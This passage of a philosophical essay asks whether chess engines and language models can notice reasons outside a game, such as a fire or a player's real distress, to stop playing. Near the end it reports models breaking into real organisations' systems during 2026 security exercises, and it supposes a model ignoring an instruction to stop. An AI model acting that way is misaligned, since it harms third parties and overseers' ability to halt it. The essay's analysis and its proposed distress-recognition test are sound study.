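The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made this difficulty central to his criticism of artificial intelligence. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), an updated edition of his 1972 book, gives the example of betting on a horse race. A person normally considers the horse's age and past results, the jockey and the competition. But the horse might be allergic to a weed growing near the track, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. Nobody could list all such facts beforehand, and a person betting doesn't work from a list. She notices the weed because she knows about this horse's allergy, and otherwise wouldn't think about weeds.

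Dreyfus argued that giving a program rules for deciding which facts matter in which situation leads to a regress. To apply the rules, the program must identify the situation it is in, and to do that it must pick out the facts about the situation that matter. That takes further rules, and so on without end. He thought that people avoid the regress because they are always already involved in some situation, with bodies and purposes that make certain things stand out.

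Chess doesn't have this problem because its rules settle in advance what matters, such as a bishop's position but not its weight. This helps explain why programmers succeeded with chess much earlier than with ordinary conversation. It also means that a program's skill at chess is no evidence that it could cope with the burning room.

The computer scientist Seymour Papert, one of Dreyfus's fierce critics, replied to his early papers in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Papert objected that so many people praised the papers because they liked the conclusions, without caring how good the arguments were. He didn't mind whether Dreyfus thought machines would play chess or table tennis. Papert's warning also applies to the story of the burning room, which is very persuasive to anyone who already dislikes the idea of a thinking machine.

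The regress argument shows that rules for relevance can't all rest on further rules, but it leaves open that a system could learn relevance through training. Sellars gave the same answer to a similar regress, after showing that following a rule can't always mean consulting a statement of it. A network that has learned from millions of examples which details people respond to doesn't need a rule to pick out the call from the hospital as important. Dreyfus's argument is strong against the programmer who keeps adding to her list, but we have to test a trained system to find out whether it picks out the right details.

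### What caring would add

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* treats the rigidity of machines and their lack of feelings as separate objections. A system could recognize the smoke as a reason to stop and still be indifferent to it, like Clara.

John Haugeland's remark that computers don't give a damn comes from a paper about understanding language. He argued that a reader can't understand many of the stories people tell unless she cares about who she is and about things like guilt, self-respect, life and death. On this view, a program that classifies fire as more important than chess has at most learned how people rank the two.

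The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith developed Haugeland's idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do "reckoning" and contrasts it with "judgment", which requires a commitment to the world itself and not just to one's representation of it. The fire alarm can illustrate the difference. When it goes off, the grandfather gets up to look, because burnt toast often sets it off. He also gets up if the alarm is silent but he thinks he smells something. He uses the alarm as evidence about the kitchen, which is what concerns him. The engine with the smoke alarm attached would respond only to the signal, so it would stop the game for burnt toast and keep playing through a fire if the alarm's battery were flat.

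So caring, in Smith's sense, has effects that other people can see. Someone who cares whether there is a fire goes to check, doubts her first impression and isn't satisfied when the noise stops. Caring needn't involve a strong feeling at the time. A nurse at the end of a long night shift may feel only tiredness as she gets up to see why a monitor is beeping, but nobody would say she doesn't care about her patients.

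Critics of machines often add that a program has nothing to lose. This is true in the burning room if a copy of the engine exists on another computer, and if nobody else is in the room, the engine has no reason to stop playing. But most reasons for stopping a game don't concern the player's own safety. The grandfather lets go of the girl's finger although his own hand is comfortable. A program with nothing to fear for itself could still, in principle, respond to what was happening to its human opponent. Whether it could do so without feeling anything is part of the dispute about consciousness between Searle and his critics.

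### Programs that know what fires are

A language model doesn't fit the second premise. Its training text covers fires, smoke alarms, chess and people who were too absorbed in something to notice danger. If someone asks a model whether to finish a chess game in a burning house, it will say no and explain why. *Computation chess and language in artificial intelligence* uses chess as its example of a finite domain with fixed rules, and language as its example of an unbounded domain with open-ended rules. A program that learns from language therefore gets practice with open-ended problems, which chess doesn't provide.

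Answering the question correctly is easier than noticing that it has come up. Suppose a woman playing chess with a model types, "Knight to f3. Sorry I'm slow, my eyes are stinging and there's a funny smell from the boiler." The model could play its next move, with or without first saying that it hopes she feels better soon. Or it could tell her to leave the house, get some fresh air and forget about the game until she is safe. She hasn't used the word "danger" or asked for advice. A model that plays on has all the knowledge it needs but doesn't apply it, like Ben, who doesn't connect the smoke with himself.

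Some test set-ups allow a model only to play. In the chess test by Kolasani and colleagues, the model cannot report a problem and receives no messages from people. Although it knows about fires, it can only keep playing, as the chess engine Stockfish would. Its games are therefore no evidence of what it would do if an opponent told it about a fire.

A model can also stop too readily. If it stopped at every mention of fire, it would be little use in a game about firefighters or dragons. The monkeys that Bateson watched had to tell a playful nip from a bite. In games that consist of talk, a model has to tell a playful cry for help from a real one, and the two may use exactly the same words.

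### Distress during a game

Role-playing games are the hardest case, because pretending to be in trouble is often the point. Human players sometimes agree beforehand on a word, unrelated to the story, that means the game must stop. A model can respond to such a word just as an engine responds to "quit". Recognising real distress when nobody has agreed on a signal takes more than responding to a command.

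A test could use pairs of conversations. In both, a player's character is trapped in a collapsed mine. In one, the player writes, "I can't breathe, the dust is everywhere." In the other, she writes, "I can't breathe, and my inhaler's upstairs." Mines don't have an upstairs, so the inhaler belongs to the player. If the model breaks off the story in a share $h$ of the conversations where the distress is real and a share $f$ of those where it is acted, the simplest measure of whether it can tell them apart is

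$$h-f.$$

A model that always stops the game, or never does, scores 0. A model that stops it in 90 of 100 real cases and 30 of 100 acted ones scores 0.6.

The two mistakes aren't equally bad, however. Let $c$ be the harm done by interrupting a story needlessly and $k$ the harm done by ignoring someone who needs help. If the chance that the distress is real is $p$, interrupting is better when

$$pk>(1-p)c,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad p>\frac{c}{c+k}.$$

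If ignoring real distress is 99 times as bad as stopping a game needlessly, a chance of real distress above 1 per cent is enough to justify stopping. A person who suspects real distress usually asks, "Is that you or your character?" before ending the game. The question barely interrupts play and normally resolves the doubt. A model can ask it too, so a tester should count such a question as a success.

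Developers may train models to respond to particular phrases about suicide or medical emergencies, so a model could do well on the test by recognising those phrases. The test should therefore include distress expressed without the usual words, such as a child whose chess moves get slower and who then types, "when is mum coming back". It should also include instructions that discourage stopping, such as an order to win or never to step out of character. A model that responds to the child's message when it has no other task, but ignores it when told to win, can recognise that the message matters but gives it too little weight. The signs of distress should sometimes appear only after fifty moves of ordinary play, when most of the conversation has been about the game.

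Success would be good evidence that a model can recognise reasons from outside a game, but weaker evidence that it cares in Smith's sense. A tester could look for caring by having the player reply "I'm fine" in a way that doesn't fit what she wrote before, then seeing whether the model asks again or accepts the answer and goes back to the mine.

### Taking reality for a game

A player can also make the reverse mistake and treat something real as a game. In Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* (1985), a gifted boy plays simulated battles to train as a fleet commander. In what he believes is his final examination, he destroys the enemy's planet. The adults then tell him that the ships and the planet were real.

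*Computers can only play games* points out that the novel matches a thought experiment by Nik Prassas, in which someone carries out drone strikes without hesitation in what he thinks is a war game and later learns that they were real. His actions are the same in either case, and the cases differ only in what Prassas calls "the almost infinite difference in moral gravity". Prassas thinks this difference depends on a human feeling that a computer can't have. The essay expresses the same worry and raises the question of how much we should leave to systems that kill a person as efficiently as they capture a pawn.

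The worry is reasonable, but the comparison with Ender doesn't fit an engine. Ender understands that a game is less serious than a war, which is why he is willing to destroy the planet and why he is horrified afterwards. Like Ann, he lacked a fact, because the adults hid it from him. An engine put in charge of drones wouldn't be mistaking the war for a game, because it doesn't take even chess to be a game, as opposed to something more serious like a war.

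A language model has learned the contrast from its training text and can apply it wrongly. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security exercises. A model might take the same steps whether or not it believed its target was part of the exercise, so a break-in alone doesn't show which it believed. If it thought the target was part of the exercise, its position was a little like Ender's, and if it knew the target was real, its position was more like Clara's.

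Someone who isn't sure whether she is in a game can reason like the person who hears a cry for help. If Ender had thought there was even one chance in a hundred that the planet was real, he should have refused to fire, because destroying a real world would be far worse than failing an examination. Testers make this reasoning harder for a model when they often show it invented emergencies. The model may learn to predict that the next emergency is invented too, and the prediction will usually be correct. Schoolchildren who have been through dozens of fire drills have the same reason to doubt an alarm, so schools teach them to walk out every time, whether or not they think there is a fire.

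### Being stopped by someone else

When the girl's grandmother calls her to supper, she leaves the board whether or not she sees why supper can't wait, so her leaving isn't evidence of what she understands. If she smells burning and gets up without being told, she has recognised a reason to stop, which is evidence of what she understands.

Programs can also be stopped for reasons outside the game. Some owners of Go programs took them offline to fix a weakness after a cheat learned to make them pass too early, and only the owners knew the reason. Similarly, an operator can stop a robot arm by cutting its power, regardless of what the robot represents. This is an advantage when lives are at stake because it works even on a machine that understands nothing, but someone nearby has to be paying attention. In Moscow, several such people were present, and the boy's finger was still in the claw for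 about 15 seconds.

A program that could recognise reasons to stop would be most useful where nobody is watching, such as in a late-night conversation between a model and someone playing alone. It would still need the switch. The girl might be right that the smell is only toast, but her grandparents would be alarmed if she stayed at the board for that reason after they had told her to get out. A program that usually judges emergencies well could also ignore an instruction to stop, with more confidence and less excuse than the girl.

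After a game stops for an outside reason, the players have to decide whether to resume from the same position, start over or abandon it. If the grandfather spends ten minutes putting out a pan fire, the girl may still be waiting with her hand on her rook when he returns, or neither of them may feel like playing. An engine given the old position will play on as it would have without the interruption. The boy in Moscow had his finger put in plaster and, according to Michigan Public (2022), went back to the tournament the next day.
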